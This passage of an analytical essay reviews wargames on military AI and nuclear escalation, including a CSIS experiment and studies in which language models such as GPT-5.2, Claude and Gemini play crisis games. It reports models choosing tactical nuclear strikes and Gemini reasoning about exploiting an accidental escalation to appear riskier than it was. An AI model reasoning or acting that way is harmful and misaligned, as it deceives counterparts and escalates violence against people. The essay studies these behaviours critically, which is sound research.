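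He also thinks that how much risk a country takes depends on how secure it feels. A government that is confident of its second-strike capability has little reason to automate nuclear decisions, but one that fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack may be tempted to. Autocrats might also welcome machines because they distrust their soldiers. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that Chinese leaders want to use AI to steer military operations from Beijing, not to delegate them. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the PLA, none of which involved nuclear decisions.

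These doubts apply less to ship defences, which navies have allowed to fire automatically for decades. A president who would never let a computer launch a nuclear missile might still let one protect a carrier. Any mistake would then happen in a conventional clash, and leaders would make the nuclear decisions afterwards, under pressure.

AI Frontiers describes time pressure on leaders as a greater danger than machines in command. Leaders traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a report of a nuclear attack and decide how to respond. Missiles that use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors could cut that to less than ten. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them. A shorter crisis would leave less time to discard bad ideas, even if people made every decision.

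AI could also give leaders more time. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that autonomous systems might lower the risk of nuclear escalation by making communications more resilient and helping countries buy time. If software detects an apparent launch a few minutes sooner, a president can use those minutes to check whether it is real. Scharre, whose "flash war" is among the best-known warnings about escalation, and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. They revisited that judgement in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026). The benefit depends on whether governments use the time saved by faster detection to think or to respond sooner.

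Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Governments would share information about the machine-learning systems their militaries deploy. This could reduce accidents, and it would also support the weakest premise in the case for deterrence, which is that an opponent knows what an automated weapon will do. But a government would have to reveal some of what it now keeps secret, and the other side would have to believe what it disclosed.

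## What happens when one side does not know how much its rival relies on AI?

Governments keep most details of their military AI secret. In a crisis over Taiwan, American and Chinese leaders would each have to guess how much of the other side's behaviour came from software. A government that can't tell what its rival's machines will do may assume the worst and strike early, or it may hold back for fear of triggering an escalation.

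CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, published in June 2024, describes an experiment on this question. Players who did not know how their rival used AI behaved much like players who did, until the rival attacked their own country. After that, the players who did not know chose stronger conventional strikes than those who did. The experiment was small, and that difference could be due to chance.

Uncertainty about a rival's reliance on AI is likely to affect deterrence. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that a deterrent threat has to come with reassurance, because an opponent who expects to be attacked anyway gains nothing by backing down. That reassurance is hard to believe if the opponent doesn't know whether a decision left to a machine can be reversed. Showing what the machine does would help, but secrecy makes this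 difficult, and even the engineers who build a model may not be able to explain a particular output.

### The experiment

CSIS's Futures Lab ran two exercises in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, which has a defence treaty with Orange State, a small country in a territorial dispute at sea with Purple State. Green and Purple both have nuclear weapons and could retaliate after a nuclear attack. The designers invented the countries to reduce the effect of players' opinions about the United States and China.

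The organisers divided the players at random into two groups and sent them to separate rooms. Both groups received the same briefing, except for the intelligence on Purple's AI. The informed group knew that Purple's AI was about equal to Green's. The uninformed group knew that Purple had AI but not how far its leaders and forces relied on it.

The game was what wargamers call 1.5-sided, meaning that nobody played Purple and the designers scripted its moves. They had Purple escalate in every round, whatever the players did, and did not tell the players this.

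In the first round, Purple and Orange were in a crisis but not at war. Each player chose three of 24 possible steps. Six were diplomatic, six informational, six military and six economic, and each was graded from 1 to 6 by how escalatory it was.

In the second round, Purple fired 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Half were intercepted. The rest damaged a frigate, destroyed an ammunition depot and killed up to 20 of Orange's military personnel. Four military advisers from Green also died.

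The third round was a much larger war. Purple tried to kill Orange's leaders and attacked Green itself, including its intelligence satellites, early-warning radars, bomber bases and submarine ports. Green lost a tenth of its air and naval forces. Purple then threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green kept fighting.

In the second and third rounds, players chose a military response and which part of Purple's battle network it should hit. A battle network links sensors, communications, computers that process information, the leaders and software that make decisions, and weapons. Players also rated the escalation their response might provoke, on a six-point scale from no risk to a large nuclear attack on civilians.

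### One difference out of six

CSIS reports six comparisons between the groups:

| What CSIS compared | Round | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of diplomatic, informational, military and economic steps | 1 | No |
| How escalatory those steps were | 1 | No |
| Part of the battle network to attack | 2 and 3 | No |
| Perceived risk of nuclear escalation | 2 | No |
| Perceived risk of nuclear escalation | 3 | No |
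| Strength of the military response | 3 | Yes |

In the third round, the informed players mostly chose limited strikes, which they hoped would leave Purple a way out. The uninformed players wanted to "escalate to de-escalate", that is, to hit Purple hard enough to make it stop. They used force to make up for the intelligence they lacked, though they stayed below the nuclear threshold. CSIS sees this as a possible new path to inadvertent escalation, in which a government tests a rival's capabilities to reduce its own uncertainty.

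With six comparisons, one significant result is weak evidence. If knowledge of Purple's AI made no difference to anything, each test would still have a 5 percent chance of finding a difference. For six independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26, or 26 percent.

The same people supplied the answers for all six tests, so the tests are not fully independent and the true figure is probably somewhat lower. A common correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.8 percent here.

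The players also talked to each other before choosing, so one persuasive person could sway a whole room. Two exercises with two rooms each would give only four conversations. If each room independently had an even chance of leaning towards heavy or limited strikes, there would be a 1 in 16 chance, or about 6 percent, that both uninformed rooms would lean towards heavy strikes and both informed rooms towards limited ones. A test that treats every player as a separate piece of evidence would not account for this.

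The five results without a significant difference are no stronger as evidence. With 14 players in one group and 15 in the other, the experiment could reliably detect a difference in a yes-or-no choice only if the groups differed by at least about 52 percentage points. It was even less sensitive than the Hoover game, whose null results had the same weakness.

CSIS's overall test may understate one difference between the groups in the first round. Informed players chose steps at level 3, in the middle of the scale, 14 times (36 percent of their choices), while uninformed players did so 23 times (60 percent). Informed players chose the mildest steps ten times and uninformed players four times. CSIS suggests that uninformed players were probing Purple to find out what it could do, while informed players trusted its AI to notice a weak signal. Taken alone, a gap this large at level 3 would arise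 by chance only about 3 percent of the time. But that figure probably overstates the evidence, because level 3 was singled out from six levels after the results were in, and each player made three choices, which may not be independent.

Those percentages also don't match the number of players. They imply 38 or 39 choices per group, or about 26 players in total at three choices each, but 29 players would have made 87 choices. Some players may have left early or handed in incomplete forms. CSIS also says that no player relied on a single kind of step, yet it says that "over 60 percent" used several kinds. Both could be true if the second figure counts players who used three different kinds, but CSIS does not explain it.

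### How the players reasoned

The discussions suggest that uncertainty led players to try diplomacy at first and force only later. In the first round, the uninformed players made more diplomatic approaches than the informed ones because they wanted to reach Purple's leaders directly, whatever advice those leaders were getting from their software. Some proposed moving ships and aircraft away from Purple.

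Both groups also wanted more surveillance of Purple. The uninformed players wanted to find out whether Purple was using AI that might misread their intentions. But Purple might notice the extra aircraft and sensors and send forces in response. CSIS still reads these discussions as evidence against the idea that AI pushes rivals into inadvertent escalation, because both groups looked for ways to avoid escalation through diplomacy and better intelligence.

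The informed players worried that Purple's automated warning system might mistake a show of resolve for preparations to attack. They took comfort in the rarity of war, arguing that past data would include many surveillance flights and few wars, so a program trained on it would probably not predict war from one more flight. This is only partly reassuring, because a warning system that almost never predicts war would be useless to the armed forces that bought it. Its designers therefore have a reason to make it more sensitive and accept more false alarms. The system could also respond unpredictably to a deployment larger than any in its training data.

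In the third round, the informed players talked more about the danger of a limited nuclear strike, but their risk ratings were not significantly different. Their restraint may therefore have come as much from fear of nuclear war as from understanding Purple's AI.

### Attacking the systems that advise leaders

The two groups did not differ significantly in the targets they chose, but they gave different reasons for their choices. Uninformed players preferred to hit weapons, since destroying a missile launcher reduces the threat no matter how Purple makes its decisions. They considered cyberattacks but favoured physical strikes, which are quick and visible.

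Informed players wanted to disrupt the decision layer, for example by feeding false data to the AI that helps Purple's leaders analyse the crisis. They hoped this would slow events down and give people time to respond. CSIS describes their other preferences inconsistently, saying first that they preferred to target both the processing and decision layers, then that they wanted to limit attacks on processing. They wanted to limit these attacks because large data centres often share sites with energy and telecommunications networks, so an attack could kill civilians and look like an attack on the population.

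Slowing a rival's decisions could easily go wrong, even if it sounds safer than destroying its forces. Some uninformed players feared that cutting Purple's communications would make bad algorithms worse, because the software would keep giving advice based on old information. Purple's leaders might then act on a picture of the war that was hours out of date. They also would not know whether Green was trying to blind them before a nuclear attack, when it only wanted to buy time.

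CSIS's most serious example of this danger is a "dead hand", a system like the one the Soviet Union built so it could retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack had killed its leaders. If a country's system treated silence from the capital as a sign of such an attack, cutting communications could help trigger the system.

The informed players' plan also had a contradiction, because Green would have trouble confusing Purple's AI and communicating through it at the same time. In the third round, the players said their limited strikes were signals to Purple's algorithms as well as to its leaders, but a program full of false data can't be relied on to read a signal correctly.

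A state may also be unable to tell whether its AI has been attacked. The Atlantic Council warns that complex military AI can fail by accident in ways that are hard to distinguish from foreign interference. If a Chinese program broke down by itself during a crisis, the failure could therefore look like an American cyberattack.

### Is knowing more always safer?

CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. It argues that earlier warnings about escalation came mostly from literature reviews and illustrative games, and that AI could support deterrence by reducing uncertainty. This last claim is plausible, but Lonergan cites Edward Geist's view that AI will instead increase uncertainty by improving deception, acting as a "fog of war machine". Geist thinks this could help nuclear deterrence, because neither side could be sure of finding all the other's weapons.

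The experiment cannot show whether AI made the players more or less aggressive, because it had no group whose rival lacked AI. RAND's game had the same gap. The informed players also learned that the two sides were about equal, which was reassuring. Players who learned that Purple was far ahead might have been more alarmed than those who knew nothing.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a much larger series of games about cyberattacks and nuclear command, set in a crisis between two invented nuclear powers. The games suggest that knowing too much, or thinking one does, can be dangerous. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons, some learned that the enemy had such a weapon against them, and others were in both situations or neither.

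Fear of the enemy's cyber weapon gave teams no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. The teams that had a cyber weapon took the greatest risks, including attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams were confident that they could protect their ability to retaliate by letting lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons or by relying on automation, but both measures make an accidental launch more likely.

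These findings are consistent with the CSIS result, because knowing how a rival uses AI differs from having a weapon that can disable its command system. But the informed players in the CSIS game used what they knew to choose Purple's decision layer as a target. If they had also been sure the attack would work, they might have become as bold as the teams with a cyber weapon. A government that expects such an attack also has a reason to hand more decisions to local commanders or machines in advance. Schneider's evidence is stronger because it comes from far more teams, though it concerns cyber weapons rather than AI.

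### What carries over to Taiwan

The United States and China are probably closer to the uninformed group. Each knows that the other has military AI, but neither can be sure how much the other's leaders or commanders rely on it. Chinese doctrine also calls for attacks on networks like the one in the game, and CNAS (2020) urged American forces to prepare for an opponent skilled in such "system destruction operations".

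The third round is much less like a Taiwan crisis of the kind in the Hoover game. Its only significant result appeared after Purple had struck Green's territory, so it provides little evidence of what officials would do during a quarantine or after a misfire at sea. The earlier rounds are more relevant, but the experiment found no clear difference in them. Green also had a treaty with Orange, whereas the United States has no defence treaty with Taiwan and has not said whether it would fight. Purple's dispute with Orange was over territory at sea, while Beijing claims the whole of Taiwan and may accept more risk to get it.

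Using invented countries removed some prejudices that would matter in a real crisis. American officials who expect China to attack might assume the worst about what they don't know of its AI. The fictional setting was also an imperfect disguise, since 59 percent of the players Schneider and her colleagues surveyed said they had thought of a real country while playing, though they named many different ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), a survey of national security practitioners, warns that decision-makers' beliefs about AI matter as much as its actual capabilities.

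Both sides in the CSIS game also knew they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, and Horowitz expects that assurance to make governments more careful. If Beijing doubted that its smaller arsenal would survive, an attack on its decision systems would frighten it more than the same attack did in the game.

CSIS cautions that its study had few observations, and that differences in players' age, gender or experience could have affected them. It wants to add more players from outside the United States, and groups facing a rival with no AI or with more AI than they have. It also acknowledges that experts may fail to anticipate change.

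No one appears to have published a replication. William & Mary, an American university, ran a US–China wargame on how each side would react to the other's use of AI in strategic decisions. But its organisers designed the crisis to end in a nuclear confrontation, so the ending cannot show whether AI makes one more likely. A larger version of the CSIS experiment should be possible, since more than 60 players with similar experience took part in three simulations for CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, an earlier study of escalation in Ukraine.

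### Talking before a crisis

CSIS wants Americans and Chinese to play such games together before a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, through unofficial exercises and dialogues on how automation and networks of long-range weapons affect escalation. It also suggests that arms control should cover attacks on the processing and decision layers of a nuclear rival's network, since these may matter more than the number of weapons each side has.

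The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 is a modest step in this direction. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes the dialogue and the planned channel for AI incidents as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other. Neither government can verify what the other says. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal mainly with incidents such as an AI agent breaking into computer systems, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Neither side would learn from such exchanges how far the other's commanders rely on AI.

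A government that fully explained how AI advises its leaders would tell its rival which system to deceive, as the informed players' choice of target suggests. The government could more safely share a few facts that reduce fear without helping an attacker, for example that no program can order a nuclear launch when communications fail. The rival would still have to take this on trust.

US and Chinese military officers have begun to discuss crises directly. A new working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. In August, Admiral Paparo had met the general in charge of China's Eastern Theatre Command, whose forces would lead a fight over Taiwan. But such contacts tend to fail when most needed. Beijing suspended an earlier military hotline in August 2022 because US House Speaker Nancy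 Pelosi had visited Taiwan.

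## Do language models play the crisis as people do?

In the Hoover game, language models chose many of the same actions as people, but used the AI weapon differently and barely argued about what to do. In later experiments, mostly about nuclear crises, the same model could be restrained in one game and reckless in another.

### Why researchers let models play

Language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, learn to write from huge amounts of text. Researchers can give a model the same briefing as a human team and ask it for orders. Schneider needed three years to get 580 people through one series of games. Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, write in War on the Rocks that models can play hundreds of games in hours, while people take months to play dozens. Using models would end the Hoover game's shortage of teams if they play as people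 do.

Officials may also ask models for advice in a real crisis. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, say the American government already uses them to plan scenarios and suggest courses of action. They imagine a staff officer who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks it how to deter an attack. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes wargames in which intelligence officers test AI assistants, and a platform on which models can also play. Researchers who want to know what advice officials would get don't need the model to behave like a person.

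Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between models provide evidence only about models. League and Dawson agree, but they expect people and machines to make more decisions together, so they want wargames to include both.

### The Hoover game with simulated teams

Lamparth and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o play the Hoover game. A single model simulated a whole team. It received the briefing and descriptions of six players, wrote about 1,050 words of discussion among the players for each move, and then marked the team's choices.

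Over the two moves, a team could choose from 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the human teams did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The oldest and least capable model was therefore the closest to people by this measure. The counts probably overstate the similarity for all three models, because an action counted as a match if the difference was not statistically significant. With 48 human teams and 80 games per model, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 26 percentage points or more for an action that half the teams chose.

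The models also differed from people on how to set the AI weapon. GPT-3.5 favoured automatic fire more than the human teams, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o favoured manual firing control. After the accident, all three models increased weapons production more often than the human teams. GPT-3.5 also called up reservists or conscripts more often, and GPT-4o used special operations more.

Including the president's three priorities in the briefing affected the models differently. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels and to use the AI weapon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not, but they gave fewer orders to hold fire.

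In the simulated debates, the invented officials made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the officials had to argue their way to an agreement did not help. Longer debates led to more aggressive choices and more actions in total, so a researcher who sets the length of the debate partly sets how aggressive the team will be.

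In another test, the researchers described every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or every player as an "aggressive sociopath". The descriptions made no significant difference to any model's choices in either move. That is a serious weakness if models are to stand in for people, because a wargame is supposed to show how decisions depend on who makes them.

OpenAI has since released several newer generations of models, so the exact preferences of these three are out of date. The method is still useful because it compares models with people who played the same game, which most later studies do not do.

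### One game at George Mason University

George Mason University's adaptation of the Hoover scenario, played in December 2023, is the only one of these experiments in which a model faced a human China team over Taiwan. Jaffer and Jones report that two American committees, one of people and one played by GPT-4, separately handled the same crisis.

The human committee was much more coercive than GPT-4. It set red lines, launched cyberattacks, imposed broad sanctions and escorted merchant ships through the Strait. When China attacked an American satellite, the committee called the attack an act of war. GPT-4 proposed high-level talks and looked into legal action over the satellite.

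The China team backed down against the human committee but attacked Kinmen and Matsu when it faced GPT-4. Jaffer and Jones suggest that GPT-4's caution encouraged the attack. It may have, but one game per committee is too few to tell. If the China team had tossed a coin in each game to decide whether to attack, there would still have been a one in four chance that it attacked only when facing GPT-4.

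Mirror imaging is another possible explanation. The Americans who played China may have acted on the idea, common in American strategic thinking, that weakness invites aggression. They were not fully separated from the human committee, since some conversations took place during its meetings, so they may have been reacting to people they had heard in one game and to written text in the other.

The details also make it hard to draw a simple lesson about toughness. The human committee had decided that Kinmen and Matsu could not be defended and did not authorise force to protect them, so if its threats saved the islands, they were partly a bluff. GPT-4 was not always cautious. Late in the game, it responded to a Chinese build-up by signalling that it might escalate.

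The game is more informative about GPT-4 as an adviser. It suggested plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and public communication that the human committee had not considered. Committee members said afterwards that they would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had raised them. But GPT-4 did not answer some of the organisers' questions.

### Nuclear crises between models

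Language models' reputation for aggression comes mainly from games between invented countries. In an early experiment that Elbaum and Panter summarise, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, including Schneider and Lamparth, had each of five models play eight countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated, and some sudden jumps went as far as nuclear weapons.

Elbaum and Panter reran a version of this game with a small model, Mistral-7B. When they asked it to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent. Making its output less random reduced the score by 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. However, they ran each setting only ten times. Their score also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand could have received a low score.

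*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London, reports a more elaborate series of 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

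Payne found tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 20 of the 21 games. The models never chose any of the eight concessions, even when they were losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but in two of those cases a random accident in the software had escalated a lesser choice.

The 95 percent figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne seems to count every game in which a side reached tactical nuclear use or a higher step on the scale, and two of those higher steps are threats of a strategic strike. An accident could also turn a threat into a strike. Still, the models discussed tactical nuclear strikes as a legitimate way to pressure an opponent, although no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

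The accidents are the part of Payne's game closest to the Hoover scenario. In 86 percent of the games, the software replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one at least once, and told only that model. The model could explain the mistake in its next public statement, but some of the reasoning Payne quotes is about how to exploit it. Gemini, for example, wrote that an accident had made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and that it would use this to secure its gains. A model that reasons this way would be poorly suited to drafting an apology after a misfire near Taiwan.

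GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when the game had a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six games and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. Payne suggests that its training made it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. However, the deadline games also used different scenarios, including one in which intelligence warned of an imminent nuclear attack, and Payne acknowledges that the study cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

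### What later tests found

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project by CSIS and Scale AI, asked eight models separate questions instead of having them play a game, and collected about 380,000 answers. In questions about a crisis or war, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. Nuclear threats were much more common, and together with nuclear use they made up 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model.

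Payne's figure refers to whole games, and a game contains many decisions. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, independently of the others, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ = 0.47, or 47 percent.

So even a model that almost always avoids nuclear weapons could use them in nearly half of such games. This explains part of the gap between the two studies, but Payne's models still used nuclear weapons much more readily.

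The models' answers also varied with the country they advised. Averaged over the eight models, 31 percent of answers included a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10 percent when it advised the United States. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The models therefore seem to draw on descriptions of each country in their training texts.

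*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a harsher test, in which nine models advised a nuclear-armed country against an opponent that could not retaliate. The instructions said the country's leaders expected to win, and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory. Four models launched in nearly every run, even when their side was about to win without launching.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so it shows how much the set-up matters:

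| Set-up | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Separate questions, no opponent (Jensen and colleagues) | Under 2% of answers |
| Games without a deadline (Payne) | 1 of 6 games |
| Games with a deadline (Payne) | 8 of 8 games |
| A launch guarantees victory, English prompt (Touchent) | 90 of 90 runs |

The figures in Payne's rows and his total may be too high for the same reason. Model settings also differed between studies, but those differences probably don't explain a range this wide.

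### Training texts or the rules of the game?

Panda and Reddie attribute the models' aggression to the training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy, by writers such as Schelling and Kahn, are about threats and resolve. Far less has been written about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it. The doubts officials express in private rarely reach the training data.

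League and Dawson suspect the design of the games instead. They set up a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let the models choose their own aims and describe their moves freely. The models avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, without demonstrations. The game turned nuclear only when the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

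Payne's rules support their suspicion. The side that chose the more escalatory action in a turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Threats of a strategic nuclear attack had their full effect only after someone used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. The scenarios also punished restraint. In one, allies had said they would reconsider their commitments if the leader backed down. In another, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". Human players might have escalated under these rules too, but Payne had no human teams for comparison.

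The rules cannot explain all of the models' behavior, however, and the models must also have had different tendencies. In Payne's games without a deadline, Claude escalated and won all six of its games against other models, while GPT-5.2 mostly held back under the same rules.

Touchent provides better evidence that training texts matter, by changing the language of the instructions while keeping the rules the same. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the sides were level, it launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. In another test, with instructions in English, ordering the model to reason in Japanese instead of English cut the launch rate from 93 to 37 percent. Touchent suggests that this is because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on the victims. The explanation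 fits Panda and Reddie's argument, but five of the nine models showed no such effect, and Touchent could not inspect the training data. Touchent also did not test Chinese, the most obviously relevant language for a crisis over Taiwan.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe 2026) describes a second George Mason game, held in November 2025, in which ChatGPT played Russia in an Arctic crisis against 15 military representatives of NATO countries. ChatGPT put steady pressure on them but never made a nuclear threat, and experts on Russia found it too measured. Wolfe thinks it was cautious partly because the instructions penalised escalation, and partly because models trained on a broad range of texts tend towards rational, consensus-style answers. Panda and Reddie also point to training texts in their essay, but to explain aggression. Since the explanation fits both results, no one can test it without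 a more specific prediction.

League and Dawson's game also had no menu of actions, unlike Payne's. This might matter because a list with many kinds of attack may suggest that attacking is expected. Jensen and colleagues checked their own menus for bias by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 40 times across all topics, but most of the alternatives they proposed resembled an option already on the list. The menu therefore probably had little effect on the answers to these single questions, though it could matter more over a long game.

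On present evidence, the goal a model receives has the largest effect on whether it escalates, and its training influences how it pursues that goal. League and Dawson are more cautious about this conclusion, because they ran each version of their game only a few times and changed both the goals and the menu of actions compared with Payne. They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed version of a model. The model would receive a goal in some runs and not in others, and in each group it would choose from a menu in some runs and act freely in the rest. This would separate the effect of the goal from that of the menu at little cost.

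### Why a thousand runs do not remove a bias

Such an experiment would measure one model accurately, but it would not show how people behave. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a butcher with a thumb on the scale, who could weigh the same steak a hundred times and get a very precise but wrong weight.

The same is true of the Hoover game. Suppose that 20 percent of real committees would let the AI weapon fire by itself, but a model playing them does so 50 percent of the time. Its bias is 30 percentage points. More runs reduce the random error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of games, but leave the bias as it was. The typical total error is the square root of the bias squared plus the random error squared:

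| Players | Games | Random error | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10 | 16 points | 30 points | 34 points |
| Model | 100 | 5 points | 30 points | 30 points |
| Model | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 30 points | 30 points |
| Human teams | 48 | 6 points | None assumed | 6 points |

The last row assumes that the human players decide as real officials would. If they don't, their decisions are also biased, and adding more players like them would not remove that bias either.

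Repeated runs are still necessary to learn what a model tends to do. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and on average a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. An earlier study, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), found that models were also inconsistent when they answered in their own words. An official could therefore get contradictory advice by asking the same model the same question twice.

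Using several models helps only if their biases differ. All three models in the Hoover comparison ordered their ships to "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than people did, so their average would still be higher than the human teams' rate. Models from different companies may share biases because they learn from many of the same texts.

Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Running more games would make that result look more certain without adding information.

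When a language model's simulation of a war over Taiwan matches human wargames, the model may be repeating what it has read about them. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay for the British defence institute RUSI, describes hundreds of runs of scenarios that include an American–Chinese war over the island in 2030. Nuclear weapons tended to appear when one side was about to lose the conventional war, and their use usually stayed limited. The first finding matches the CSIS and MIT games, in which China teams turned to nuclear weapons as their invasions failed. But Keay gave the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, which may be why it reached the same conclusion as the human players. Leaving that material out would not fully solve the problem, because the results of many human wargames are public and a model may have learned them in training.

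## How far can the result of a wargame be trusted?

A wargame can show that a chain of events is possible, how people argued at each step and which assumptions decided the outcome, but not how likely those events are.

Two of the five CSIS blockade games with free escalation ended in general war. Even if the players behaved exactly as real leaders would, five games are too few to show that 40 percent of real blockades would end that way, because the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. The risk of war also depends on whether Beijing starts a blockade at all, and the games all began with one. If the true rate were 40 percent and the chance of a blockade in a given year were 3 percent, the yearly risk of general war by this route would be 1.2 percent.

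War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* offers the rule of thumb that a wargame is not the best way to get a numerical answer. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, writes that analysts should be wary of using combat games to answer questions about deterrence, escalation or ending a war, because political questions need different information. CSIS could base its rules for missiles on test data and past battles, but no similar data exist on how China's leaders would weigh a defeat.

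Lin-Greenberg and colleagues advise designers to aim for realism rather than prediction. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, thinks this understates what their method can do, since a game that reveals why people act as they do should also help to forecast what they will do. She is right about differences between groups, which are easier to trust than the rate at which each group uses force. Suppose players are 20 percentage points more likely to use force because it is only a game. If this bias is the same for teams facing a restrained China and teams facing an assertive one, the difference between their rates is accurate even though each rate is 20 points too high. The difference will be distorted if one version of the scenario encourages bravado more than the other.

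### Who is playing

When organisers hold a game only once or twice, as Syracuse University did with its game on Beijing's options, the result depends heavily on who took part. Panda and Reddie argue that such a game is valuable largely because it shows how and why the players made their decisions, which the players can explain in a discussion afterwards. This is a good reason to hold the game, but it does not justify a headline that reports only who won.

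The players are rarely the people who would decide in a real crisis. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that expertise matters more in technical or tactical games and less in games of grand strategy, where her undergraduates play much as officials do. She also said, in The Record's *Wargames director Jackie Schneider on why cyber is one of 'the most interesting scholarly puzzles'*, that cyber specialists handle a crisis much like other players and differ mainly in detail. For example, they might call up the National Guard to help protect networks at home. These are her impressions from several series of games. The published study of her largest series leaves a detailed comparison of experts and other players to future research.

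Where players come from may affect a wargame's result more than how senior they are. When Schneider ran the same game with NATO players and in South America, the South American officers were more willing to attack the enemy's nuclear weapons early. She suggests this was because, unlike NATO officers, they had not spent decades hearing about nuclear stability.

A survey experiment, though not a wargame, gives firmer evidence on experts. Scholten and Zhirkov (2025), in *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy*, showed pairs of imaginary countries to 147 employees of the US State Department and 985 members of the public, and asked which it was more justified to attack. Both groups were less willing to attack democracies and American allies, but nearly all the effects were stronger among the experts. A game with non-expert players may therefore get the direction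 of an effect right but its size wrong. The groups did not always agree, however, as the public was more willing to attack countries with strong armed forces, while the experts were less willing to attack countries that traded heavily with the United States.

Wargames played by committees, even committees of experts, may understate the danger from one determined leader. In Schneider's series of cyber wargames, one player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal". Real advisers could not stop an American president that way, because the president alone has the authority to order a nuclear strike.

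Mirror imaging is another problem when Americans play China. In the same series, invented countries were in dispute over a region, and many teams concentrated on a port there that the briefing booklet mentioned only in passing. Schneider and colleagues noticed this most among Americans, who struggled to understand why a country would fight over a region without a strategic asset. Beijing's claim to Taiwan rests mainly on history and national unity, so Americans looking for a practical motive might misjudge what Beijing would risk.

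Schneider's remedy in *Cyber-Rattling* (Hoover Institution, 2023) is to choose the enemy team carefully and play the game many times with different kinds of experts. If the enemy always behaves the same way, the players are probably biased. But changing the players will not help much if every available expert learned about China from the same books.

### Playing with nothing at stake

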